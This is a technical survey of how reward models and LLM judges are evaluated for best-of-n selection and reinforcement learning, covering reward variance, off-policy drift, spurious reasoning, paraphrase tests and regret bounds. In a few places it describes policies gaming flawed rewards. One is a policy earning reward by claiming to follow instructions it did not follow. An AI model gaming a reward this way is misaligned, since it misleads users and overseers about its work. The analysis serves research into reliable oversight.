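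For best-of-n, benchmark accuracy remains somewhat informative among decent reward models, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the figure of 0.87. The correlation among the nine matched models is 0.71, and it falls to 0.35 when the lowest-scoring model is excluded.

Low accuracy does not always lead to poor results either. In Ma and colleagues' study, InternLM2-1.8B was the least accurate of the six reward models, at 54 percent, but came second in both best-of-16 and reinforcement learning. InternLM2-20B was 66 percent accurate, but the policy trained against it scored 0.08, below the untrained policy's 0.14. The training runs had no KL penalty and seem to have been unstable, since the policy trained with one Skywork model scored 0.36 in one subject area and 0.02 in another. Best-of-16 involved no training, so instability cannot explain InternLM2-1.8B's second place there. The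 benchmark pairs came from Gemini-3-Flash, a far stronger model than the half-billion-parameter policy, so accuracy on them may be a poor predictor of how well a reward model chooses among that policy's much weaker answers.

For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the reward model itself. Their comparison of two reward models, trained with the same recipe from different starting models, supports this advice. The one that started from the policy's own model scored lower on the benchmark but produced a much better policy.

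## Why equally accurate reward models train different policies

Pairwise accuracy measures only how often a reward model scores the preferred response higher, on pairs chosen before policy training begins. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of each score difference, and it applies the scores to responses that the policy writes later. Lambert and Calandra call this problem objective mismatch, a term from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to choose actions. There too, the most accurate predictor may not lead to the best actions.

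### The size of score differences

In each training step, the policy becomes more likely to write responses that scored above the average for the prompt and less likely to write those that scored below it. The further a score is from the average, the larger the change. A reward model that gives all responses nearly the same score therefore hardly changes the policy, even if it ranks them all correctly.

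Suppose a policy writes three responses to a prompt equally often, and people rate them 6 (A), 4 (B) and 2 (C). There is no KL penalty, and the first step is sized so that each response's new probability is proportional to e^score. The average rating starts at 4. Three invented reward models give these results:

| Reward model | Scores for A, B, C | Pairs in the right order | Variance of scores | Average rating after one step | Average rating in the long run |
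|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 3 of 3 | 0.007 | 4.13 | 6 |
| 2 | 1, −1, 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 4.84 | 6 |
| 3 | 0, 1, −1 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 4.31 | 4 |

Reward model 1 makes no mistakes, but the first training step with it raises the average rating less than a sixth as much as the first step with reward model 2. Reward model 2 ranks B and C in the wrong order, which does little harm because both become rarer during training. Reward model 3 has the same accuracy and variance as reward model 2, but its one mistake involves the best response. With reward model 3, the average rating falls to 4.11 after the second step and then returns to 4, because the policy ends up always writing B.

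Razin and colleagues call the fourth column the reward variance. For one prompt and one policy, it equals

½ × average of (r − r′)²

where r and r′ are the scores of two responses that the policy writes independently. They prove that the time training needs to raise the average of any reward by a fixed amount, whether the proxy score or true quality, is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

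so dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. When the variance is small, the slope that training follows is nearly flat. The proof shows that it also stays nearly flat for a while, so training cannot quickly speed up.

So for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves it arbitrarily slowly. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly but improves the policy quickly, because it scores one excellent response far above everything else. The speed depends on how often the policy already writes that response. If the policy almost never writes it, the same reward model gives nearly equal scores to almost everything the policy does write, so the best reward model depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues prove these last results for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable weight for every possible response.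 Best-of-n, however, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

Multiplying reward model 1's scores by ten would fix the problem in the example. Rescaling helps less when a reward model's large score differences are between responses that the policy rarely writes. Its scores can then vary by a typical amount across a broad dataset but be almost equal for the responses the policy is likely to write.

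For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues put all scores on a common scale and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy itself. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its score differences compressed and its rankings unchanged. The last column below follows from the rank correlations they report.

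| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses | Place by gain in ArmoRM score after one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3rd |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2nd |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1st |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4th |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6th |
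| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5th |

The compressed model ordered every pair correctly but still ranked fifth. Reward variance correlated with the gain at 0.83, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. But the five trained reward models rank in the same order by variance and by accuracy on the policy's responses, so only the compressed model's result distinguishes the two explanations, and nobody would build that model for practical use.

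In the first couple of passes, training on a proxy raised the ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM itself, whose variance was only 0.256. With longer training, the gains from the proxies levelled off sooner and could turn into losses. Variance therefore matters most in short training runs, and accuracy matters more as runs get longer.

Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, on several Pythia and Llama policies. Which reward model produced the best policy depended on the starting policy. The lowest-scoring of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but the ArmoRM score did not rise accordingly because RM-Gemma-2B was too inaccurate. This fits Lambert and Calandra's warning that a good reward model may not be the one whose score is easiest to raise.

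How much a flat reward matters also depends on the training algorithm. GRPO, a widely used one, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. That division turns reward model 1's scores into the same values as 1, 0 and −1 would give, so the uniform compression in the example would do no harm. It also enlarges any noise in the scores. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) works out the effect for rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives the total size of the adjustments for a group of G responses, a share p of them correct, as

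2G√(p(1 − p))

At p = 0.1, this is 60 percent of its maximum, while the raw variance p(1 − p) is 36 percent of its maximum.

When every response in a group gets the same reward, no rescaling helps. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) reports that about half of the sampled answers on standard mathematics datasets fall in such groups and contribute nothing to training. Choosing prompts to avoid these groups increased the accuracy gain from training by about 32 percent. The rewards in that paper came from checking answers, but a judge with a coarse scale could also give every response in a group the same reward, since Landesberg's judge tied two thirds of the pairs it scored.

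### Responses the test pairs did not contain

A reward model can be almost perfect on the original policy's responses but very wrong about the trained policy's. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) warns that a reward model may fit its training data closely and still produce a policy with high regret, which means that a much better policy was available.

Suppose one response in 1,000 from the original policy has a serious flaw that the reward model likes. People rate such responses 1 out of 7 and all others 5 on average. Only 0.2 percent of random pairs contain a flawed response, so even if the reward model gets all of them wrong, it loses at most 0.2 points of accuracy. If training makes 90 percent of responses flawed, the average rating falls from 5 to 1.4. The KL divergence is

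0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.001) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.999) = 5.9 nats

which is well below the 14 and 18 nats at which Stiennon and colleagues stopped their main policies.

Guaranteeing that a reward model stays accurate requires a limit on how much training changes the policy. If training makes no response more than W times as likely, the reward model's average error on single responses can grow by at most a factor of W. In the example, W is 900, so the average error must start out tiny for this bound to be useful. For errors on pairs, the factor can be as large as W².

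More data from the original policy may not solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a reward model that is too simple to match human preferences everywhere. With unlimited pairs from the original policy, the model reaches its best possible fit to those pairs. The best fit to the current policy's responses is generally different, so policy training can still end at the wrong policy.

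One remedy is to retrain the reward model on the same labelled pairs partway through policy training, giving more weight to pairs the current policy would be likely to write. On Reddit summaries, this raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against human-written summaries from 62.9 to 73.6 percent, as judged by another reward model.

The reweighting may explain only part of the improvement. To keep the weights stable, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, so a pair that has become e^100 times less likely keeps about 90 percent of its weight. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy rather than from the original one. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6 percent, the new penalty alone 67.5 percent and the full method 71.7 percent.

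In the table above, the reward model trained only on other models' responses had the highest accuracy on such responses, the lowest on the policy's own, and the smallest gain. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a similar result for judges trained on responses from a Llama 3 model, Qwen3-8B or the policy itself, Qwen3-1.7B. All of the judges improved on held-out data of the kind they were trained on, but training on Llama 3 or Qwen3-8B responses brought no improvement on the final task. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that policies train faster when the reward model keeps adapting to their latest responses.

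The prompts matter as well as the responses. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted the best reward model much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with the gain. The reference was again a reward model. Wen and colleagues got mixed results when they tested on the policy's own responses, possibly because of the random label noise in their reward models.

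### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A reward model may score the better of two responses higher because of something incidental, such as a bulleted list. This counts as correct when measuring accuracy, but training on that reward teaches the policy to write lists.

Lai and colleagues compared two judges that write out their reasoning, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The two were about equally accurate, scoring 74.1 and 74.7 percent on HelpSteer3, 87.9 and 88.5 percent on RewardBench 2, and 65.2 and 65.1 percent on the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The judge compared every new response with a fixed answer from another model, and the policy earned +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. The reward rose in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as judge, the policy's average over eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1. With RRM-32B,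 the policy's benchmark results got worse as training went on.

To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues checked the judges' reasons against a reference explanation for each pair. They define spurious correctness as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons miss the decisive point. On HelpSteer3 it was 40.0 percent for Qwen3-14B and 59.0 percent for RRM-32B. The fidelity score counts only verdicts that are correct for the right reason:

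fidelity = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

This gives 44.5 percent for Qwen3-14B and 30.6 percent for RRM-32B.

Across seven judges, the fidelity score had a far higher correlation with the trained policies' results than accuracy did. Much of the contrast, however, comes from RRM-32B. Leaving it out and recalculating from the published scores gives the second figure in each cell:

| Test pairs | Accuracy: all seven, then without RRM-32B | Fidelity: all seven, then without RRM-32B |
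|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37, 0.81 | 0.95, 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38, 0.66 | 0.92, 0.81 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human | 0.22, 0.65 | 0.96, 0.92 |

Without RRM-32B, fidelity is still the better predictor among the remaining six models, but accuracy is no longer a weak one. RRM-32B also differs from those six in more than its reasons. They are all Qwen3 models, like the policy, and Malik and colleagues found that a shared lineage can matter a great deal.

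Lai and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter judges from the same model on the same data. They rewarded one for every correct verdict and the other only when its reasons also matched the reference explanation. The judges' accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on all three benchmarks, but spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 44.6 percent for the first and 34.6 percent for the second. The policy supervised by the first judge averaged 57.6, and the policy supervised by the second averaged 59.7. In contrast, training the 14-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone raised its spurious correctness from 40.0 to 46.9 percent, yet the policy it supervised scored slightly higher than before, at 59.4 against 59.1.

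Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, graded the reasons. It also wrote the reference explanations, summarising several human comments for HelpSteer3 and working backwards from the label for the other two benchmarks. Lai and colleagues had people repeat the grading on 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts. Gemini's grades had an F1 score of 0.904 against theirs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is good agreement, but the sample is small and covers one judge on one benchmark. It also tests only whether Gemini can match reasons to an explanation, so other explanations could be equally valid. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest spurious correctness, at 1.6 to 5.6 percent, which is unsurprising because it graded itself against explanations it had written.

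*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) split the reasons people wrote in HelpSteer3's comments into separate points and measured what share of these a model judge's five main reasons covered. The best of 19 models covered about 40 percent. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini covered almost 50 percent less.

In one case, the user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters, and both models preferred the right response. The o3 model's explanation was that the losing advertisements were too long and left out the product's name. The smaller model from the same family credited the winner for its emoji and for a heading that claimed the limit had been met. A policy trained against the smaller model could earn rewards by claiming to follow instructions, whether or not it followed them.

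Wang and colleagues also found that training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. Coverage fell from 25 to 21 percent, and the share of reasons in which the judge praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts raised coverage to 37 percent. The policy trained with that judge scored 69.1 on creative writing, compared with 62.0 for the policy whose judge was trained on verdicts alone. But the judge rewarded for both was also more accurate on two benchmarks, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of its reasons.

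A judge that writes out its reasoning can be more accurate without being better at supervising training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that reason first with judges that give only an answer, on creative writing. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the answer-only judges often did better when used to supervise training. The written reasoning may also justify a verdict that the judge reached in some other way, so checking it is only an indirect test of what the verdict depends on.

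### Rewriting responses without changing their meaning

A more direct test is to change something that should not matter and see whether the ranking changes. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 such changes to RewardBench pairs, including adding quotation marks, putting spaces around punctuation, paraphrasing the text, introducing typos and renaming variables in code.

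RewardBench's mathematics pairs are flawed because the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. Wu and colleagues found that swapping the two formats could lower accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent. The swap was one of 28 changes they tested, and the conventional reward model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead after 18 of them.

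They then trained two reward models on the same ratings, one with the standard method and one with an added penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently.

| RewardBench section | Standard: original pairs | Standard: rewritten pairs | With paraphrase penalty: original pairs | With paraphrase penalty: rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
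| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The standard model leads in ordinary accuracy in every section. But when each reward model selected the best of 64 responses, a Llama judge more often chose those selected by the model with the paraphrase penalty. The judge also favored the policies fine-tuned on that model's selections. The model with the penalty won at most 59 percent of comparisons, and no people rated the outputs.

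Some of the 28 changes are harsher than the name "meaning-preserving" suggests. One deletes a random word, and another adds the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one. A reward model that fails on these may still be reliable on normal text. The standard model lost between 5 and 12 points on paraphrases, where the results are easier to interpret.

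### What a better choice of pairs would reveal

New pairs can expose the reward model's errors on the policy's later responses if the current policy generates them from the training prompts. A developer has to collect new pairs as the policy changes, because an earlier test cannot include responses the policy had not yet learned to produce.

A judge that favors an incidental feature, such as a bulleted list, loses accuracy on pairs where only the worse response has that feature. RM-Bench's style variations and the swapped mathematics formats both create such pairs. These pairs can only test features that someone thought of, whereas reading a judge's reasons may reveal an unexpected one.

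Accuracy on pairs cannot show that score differences are too small, whichever pairs are chosen, because compressing the scores doesn't change which response in each pair scores higher. Reward variance can, and measuring it requires no human labels, only several responses from the policy to each training prompt and a common scale for the reward models being compared. Random scores would also have high variance, so variance is useful only alongside accuracy on the same responses.

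## How much loss an agreement figure leaves open, and what to report

Someone choosing a reward model often has only a published figure to go on, such as a correlation of 0.87 or an accuracy of 75 percent. For a given correlation or accuracy, Viola considers every set of scores that does at least that well and finds the one whose selections have the highest regret. Regret is the quality of the best option minus the quality of the selected one, averaged over prompts.

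The method covers any choice among K options. In best-of-n, the options are the n responses to a prompt, so K = n. Quality runs from 0 to 1, and a regret of 1 means that choosing by score always yields an option of quality 0 when one of quality 1 is available. Viola calls a figure vacuous if it doesn't rule out a regret of 1.

### What a correlation rules out

Suppose the scores pick a response that is worse than the best one by a gap g. They must then place the worse response at least level with the best. The smallest error that does this moves both to the midpoint between them, at a cost in squared error of (g/2)² + (g/2)² = g²/2. A pooled correlation of r limits the total squared error to a share 1 − r² of the variation in quality, once someone has rescaled the scores to fit as well as possible. On a scale from 0 to 1, that variation is at most K/4 per prompt. If every prompt loses g,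 then

g²/2 ≤ (K/4)(1 − r²), so g ≤ √(K(1 − r²)/2)

The limit loosens as K grows, because the scores can be roughly right about many responses and still wrong about the one that matters. A sharper version of the argument shows that the limit a correlation r gives is vacuous unless 1 − r² is below about 2.92/K. The exact condition is slightly stricter, and under it a correlation of 0.9 gives a vacuous limit when K is 15 or more.

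An invented example shows how a reward model's scores can correlate highly with correctness while the model selects only wrong answers. Each prompt has 16 responses. Half the prompts are easy, with 15 right answers and one wrong one, and the other half are hard, with one right answer and 15 wrong ones. On an easy prompt, the reward model gives each right answer 0.94 and the wrong one slightly more. On a hard prompt, it gives the right answer 0.50, one wrong answer slightly more, and the other 14 zero. The pooled correlation between scores and correctness is 0.91, because the scores separate easy prompts from hard ones and most wrong answers to the hard prompts get zero. But best-of-16 returns a wrong answer every time, while a random pick would be right half the time.

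Pairwise accuracy would have shown the problem with this reward model, which orders only 14 of every 30 pairs of right and wrong answers correctly (47 percent).

### What pairwise accuracy rules out

The limit for pairwise accuracy is easy to prove with three responses per prompt. Three responses make three pairs. If the scores pick a response that isn't the best, they have put at least one pair in the wrong order, the one that matches the pick with the best response. (A tied score counts as an error here.) With T prompts and accuracy A, there are 3T(1 − A) misordered pairs, so at most 3T(1 − A) prompts can have a wrong pick. Each wrong pick loses at most 1, so the average loss is at most 3(1 − A). With K responses there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the same steps give

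regret ≤ (1 − A) × K(K − 1)/2

An accuracy of 90 percent therefore limits the loss to 0.30 with three responses and 0.60 with four, but sets no limit with five. Real scores could come very close to these limits. If three responses have qualities of 1, 0.02 and 0.01, moving the second one to the top misorders only one pair but lowers the quality of the selected response from 1 to 0.02.

| Options | Correlation is vacuous up to about | Pairwise accuracy is vacuous up to about |
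|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.63 | 83.3% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 90.0% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 97.8% |
| 16 | 0.91 | 99.2% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 99.8% |

With only five options, guaranteeing a loss of at most five points out of 100 for any data would require a correlation of about 0.9995 or a pairwise accuracy of 99.5 percent.

### Mean maximum rank violation

Pairwise accuracy counts misordering two nearly equal responses the same as misordering a good one and a terrible one. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes the size of the mistake into account. It comes from robotics, where researchers test control programs in simulators before trying them on real robots. Each option on each task gets a value, which is the largest real difference in quality between that option and any other that the scores put in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there are none. The MMRV is the average of these values over all options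 and tasks.

Viola illustrates it with three options on three tasks, which makes nine values. Evaluator 1 makes one mistake, swapping the best two options on the second task, whose real success rates differ by 0.2. Both swapped options get a value of 0.2 and the other seven get zero:

MMRV = (0.2 + 0.2) / 9 = 0.044

Evaluator 2 makes one such swap on every task, so six of the nine values are 0.2 and its MMRV is 0.133. The average loss is 0.2/3 = 0.067 with Evaluator 1 and 0.2 with Evaluator 2. Both evaluators have a correlation of 0.954 with the real results, although the loss is three times as large with Evaluator 2. Someone who ignored Evaluator 2 and used the option with the best average on every task would have lost only 0.167.

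The MMRV limits the loss directly. Whenever the pick is wrong, the best option and the picked one each have a value at least as large as the loss on that task. If no task has a tie for the top score, it follows that

regret ≤ (K/2) × MMRV

and K × MMRV is the limit if there are ties. For the two evaluators, 1.5 × 0.044 = 0.067 and 1.5 × 0.133 = 0.200, which are exactly their losses.

### The published figures for reward models

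Viola applied these limits to the correctness data from Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has 32 answers to each question. The data cover 14 scorers, one of which measures only length, on five benchmarks, for a total of 70 cases. With 32 options, a pooled correlation must exceed about 0.954 to limit the loss at all, and the highest in the 70 cases is 0.473. Even when the limits take into account which answers were correct, the correlation, pairwise accuracy and MMRV all fail to rule out the worst possible result, a wrong answer to every question, in 69 of the 70 cases. The exception is the MMRV of Athene-RM-70B on one benchmark, which limits the loss to 0.992.

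The actual selections were much better than that, though not always good. In 30 of the 70 cases, the reward model did worse than a rule that always returns the answer in the same position, such as the seventh. The position was chosen in hindsight as the best of 32. Because the order of the samples is arbitrary, this rule is equivalent to random selection plus the luck of choosing the best position. With about 500 questions, that luck adds at most about five percentage points.

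The correlations between benchmark scores and results from the earlier comparisons of reward models are also vacuous. The options in this case are the reward models themselves. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, but it would have to exceed 0.987 to rule anything out. Frick and colleagues report 0.80 across nine reward models, which is below the threshold of 0.84 given by Viola's formula.

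A correlation of 0.80 is too low, as a small example shows. Suppose four of nine reward models would train an excellent policy and the other five a useless one. A benchmark gives a score of 1 to the four good models and one bad one, and 0 to the rest. Its correlation with the training results is exactly 0.80, yet a developer who picks a top scorer may get the bad model. With 113 reward models, 56 of them good, a benchmark that gives 1 to all the good models and one bad one has a correlation of 0.98, and the developer may still pick the bad one.

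### A worst case, not a forecast

The worst case requires errors exactly where they do the most damage, and most real errors don't fall there, so a developer should not expect to lose everything. Among the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues tested, the one with the highest accuracy on human votes also produced the best policy, so a developer who chose by that accuracy would have lost nothing.

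Viola compared the limits with the actual regret by adding normally distributed errors to nine published tables of results. With a standard deviation of 0.08, the limit from the correlation was 31 times the regret. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it was 180 times the regret. Smaller errors cause fewer wrong picks and reduce the loss from each one, so the regret falls faster than the limit. The limit from the MMRV was closer, at 4.6 to 6.5 times the regret.

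A statistic with a loose limit can still be good for comparing reward models. In the data with 32 answers per question, Viola ranked the scorers on each benchmark by each statistic and by their actual regret. The median rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b) between the two rankings was 0.86 for pairwise accuracy, 0.66 for the MMRV and 0.64 for the pooled correlation. Without ties, these values would mean that pairwise accuracy put 93 percent of the pairs of scorers in the right order and the pooled correlation put 82 percent. When correlations were computed separately for each question and then averaged, the rank correlation with regret was 0.82, so the pooled correlation does worse mostly because of the pooling. But the accuracy and the regret came from the same responses, so the 0.86 doesn't show how well accuracy would predict results on new prompts.

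The worst case deserves more weight when the optimization method strongly exploits the reward model's errors. Best-of-n with a small n does this only weakly, but reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. Earlier sections also described reward models whose errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

### Choosing per prompt and choosing once

The limits above are for choosing a separate option on each prompt. A developer may instead want one option for all prompts, for example when deciding which of two language models to release. Being good at one of these decisions doesn't make an evaluator good at the other. Viola's proof uses two small cases, here with two language models, A and B, answering two prompts:

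| Evaluator | Model | Prompt 1: quality, score | Prompt 2: quality, score | Average quality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 0.6, 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| X | B | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Z | A | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Z | B | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Evaluator X picks the better model on both prompts, but it gives the higher average score to model B, which is worse overall. Evaluator Z picks the worse model on prompt 1 but the better model overall. So X is better for choosing a model for each prompt, and Z is better for choosing one model for all prompts. Any single number that ranks one evaluator above the other is wrong for one of these decisions. Viola uses two more cases, one where both decisions are right and one where both are wrong, to rule out a number that rises when one decision improves and falls when the other improves.

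A choice on one prompt depends only on the order of the scores for that prompt, but an average also depends on how far apart they are. Multiplying all the scores for one prompt by ten changes no choice on that prompt, but it gives the prompt ten times as much influence on the averages. MMRV and pairwise accuracy use only the order within each prompt, so even when they are perfect, choosing the option with the highest average score can give a bad result. In the three-by-three example, Evaluator 3 orders the options correctly on every task and has an MMRV of zero, but it still gives the worst option the highest average score.

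When the choice is made only once, the pooled correlation can be the more informative figure. WorldGym, a learned simulator for testing robot-control programs, has a pooled correlation of 0.785 with real trials of three programs on 17 tasks. Given the real results, that correlation guarantees that the simulator's highest-scoring program is the best one. A perfect MMRV would still allow a loss of 52 points out of 100.

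### Testing the selections themselves

Because a published agreement figure gives so little information about the worst case, a developer who plans to select outputs by a score should test the outputs it selects. For example, a developer who wants to use best-of-16 for a chatbot that answers customers' questions should test the answers that best-of-16 picks.

The developer should first write down the decision, which here is to choose one of this chatbot's 16 responses to each question, on questions like those customers send. Landesberg also puts this step at the top of a checklist for judges, but Viola found no published validation that stated its decision in full. A different decision needs a different test. For filtering a dataset, the developer should compare the kept set with a random set of the same size, and for reinforcement learning, the trained policy with the original.

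The chatbot itself should generate the candidates, with its production settings, from a random sample of real questions. Responses from an old or deliberately bad model would make the reward model look better than it is. The developer then scores all 16 responses to each question and takes the top one, as the product would. A test at n = 4 can miss errors that appear at n = 16, but it is also worth running in case weaker selection gives better answers.

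Raters then see the selected response next to one of the other 15, picked at random, and say which is better. They shouldn't know which response was selected or see any scores, and the order should vary. A random response is a better comparison than the runner-up because the purpose is to measure what selection adds. The raters also need to be independent of the reward model. People whose choices trained it, or who are equally hurried, may approve of the same mistakes. Where an answer can be checked, as with a refund rule or a line of code, checking it is better than asking raters for their opinion.

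The share of comparisons that the selected response wins shows whether selection helps, but not how much better the selection could have been. Measuring regret or recovery (the share of the possible gain over random choice) requires ratings of all 16 responses, and errors in those ratings distort the result. Suppose all 16 responses to a question are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest rating will average 1.77 points above the true quality, so even a perfect reward model will seem to have a regret of 1.77 points. To remove this inflation, one group of raters can identify the best response and a second group can rate it. This may underestimate the regret, because the first group won't always find the best response.

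Intervals should come from resampling prompts together with all their responses. For a filter, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also repeat the selection in every resample, because a different mix of prompts moves the cut-off and changes which responses pass. They set the tie-breaking rule before looking at the ratings. They record how long the kept responses are and how many prompts they cover, since a filter can raise the average rating by dropping whole groups of prompts.

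Viola recommends publishing the full table of qualities and the full table of scores, with the number of ratings behind each quality figure and the actual regret for each decision. Anyone can then calculate the loss for their own purpose, including a choice among only some of the options. For example, choosing among six control programs by one robot simulator's scores loses 1.7 points per task, but the loss rises to 14.2 points if each task offers only the two programs the simulator misranks most badly. A developer who can't release the tables should report the MMRV, the number of options, whether any task had a tie for the top score, and each option's average quality and average score. A developer who reports a correlation should say whether it is pooled or within prompts, and should never report it as the only figure.

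### How many labels the test needs

Suppose customers would prefer the selected response 60 percent of the time. With one vote per question, the 95 percent intervals, calculated as for pairwise accuracy, are:

| Questions | Responses to generate and score | Votes | Interval around 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3,200 | 200 | 53 to 67% |
| 400 | 6,400 | 400 | 55 to 65% |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 | 57 to 63% |

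Around 200 votes would detect a benefit this large about four times out of five, and 400 would also give a useful estimate of its size. Adding new questions with one vote each narrows the interval faster than adding votes on the same questions. A few dozen repeat votes are still worth collecting to measure how often two raters agree.

An average from 400 questions gives little information about rare failures. If none of the 400 selected responses contains a dangerous error, the true rate could still be about 0.75 percent, or about one in 130 answers.

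Measuring recovery takes far more labels. In Landesberg's benchmark with four responses per prompt, labels for about 490 prompts, or nearly 2,000 responses, gave an interval for recovery of 17 to 29 percent. Labels for all 5,000 prompts, or 20,000 responses, narrowed it to between 19 and 23 percent. The estimate from 490 prompts also used the judge's scores on the unlabelled prompts, so the labels alone might have given a wider interval.

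Viola calculates how many prompts it takes to extend a limit on the average loss to new prompts of the same kind. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the average loss on new prompts is at most five points, one needs 120 randomly drawn prompts if the average loss in the test is zero, 188 if it is at most one point, and 333 if it is at most two. These numbers are conservative because they hold for any distribution of losses. They don't apply to a curated benchmark, whose prompts are not a random sample.

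In Landesberg's simulation of ways to save labels, rating only the prompts where the top two scores were close gave a worse estimate of recovery than rating prompts chosen at random. The variance of the estimate was 20 percent higher with labels for a quarter of the prompts, and twice as high with labels for half. The judge's top scores were tied on almost every prompt, so a small gap was a poor sign of where the choice mattered. For finding prompts where a stronger judge should take over, asking the judge for a confidence interval on each score worked better than using the gap. The width of the interval had a correlation of 0.26 with the benefit of handing over the choice, while the gap had a correlation of almost zero.

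As with pairwise accuracy, a comparison of two reward models depends only on the cases where they differ. If both choose from the same 16 responses to each question and their picks differ on 300 of 1,000 questions, only those 300 need human votes.

### Labelling the pairs that reward models dispute

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, take this idea much further. They look for the pairs of responses on which two reward models disagree most and label only those. They rescale each reward model's scores so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1. For reward models A and B and responses 1 and 2, the disagreement is

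| [s_A(1) − s_A(2)] − [s_B(1) − s_B(2)] |

where s_A and s_B are the rescaled scores. It is largest when one reward model strongly favours response 1 and the other strongly favours response 2.

Luo and colleagues had a varied group of language models write five responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which makes 10,000 possible response pairs. They matched ten reward models against each other, and for each of the 45 matches they took the ten response pairs the two models disputed most, 450 in all. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response was better, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the wins into a ranking of the reward models. The ranking stayed nearly the same with only five pairs per match, and it was stable over five runs with new prompts. It changed much more from run to run when the ten pairs per match were chosen at random.

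The results look very different from those on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which does much better there, came last of the ten, agreeing with the judge on 24.9 percent of its disputed pairs. An older and larger model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, came first with 91.6 percent.

These percentages measure how often a reward model is right on the pairs where it disagrees most with another reward model, so they differ from ordinary accuracies. When two reward models prefer opposite responses, exactly one of them is right, so the average over all ten has to be close to 50 percent, and it is 49.9. A low figure means that a reward model is usually wrong on these pairs, which may be a tiny share of those it would ever score. The rescaling also affects which pairs count as most disputed. One extreme score squeezes the rest of a reward model's scores together, and the most disputed pairs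 are then mostly those where the other model's scores are furthest apart.

Three researchers also judged 200 of the disputed pairs, and their majority vote matched Claude's choice 94.5 percent of the time, far above the agreement of about 70 to 80 percent that labellers usually reach. This suggests that most of these pairs have a clearly better response and that one of the reward models is wrong. Some disputes look more like a matter of taste. In one published example, someone asks what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers explain that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth, but a Skywork model prefers the shorter one and the judge prefers the longer one. Luo and colleagues count the model's preference as a bias towards short answers.

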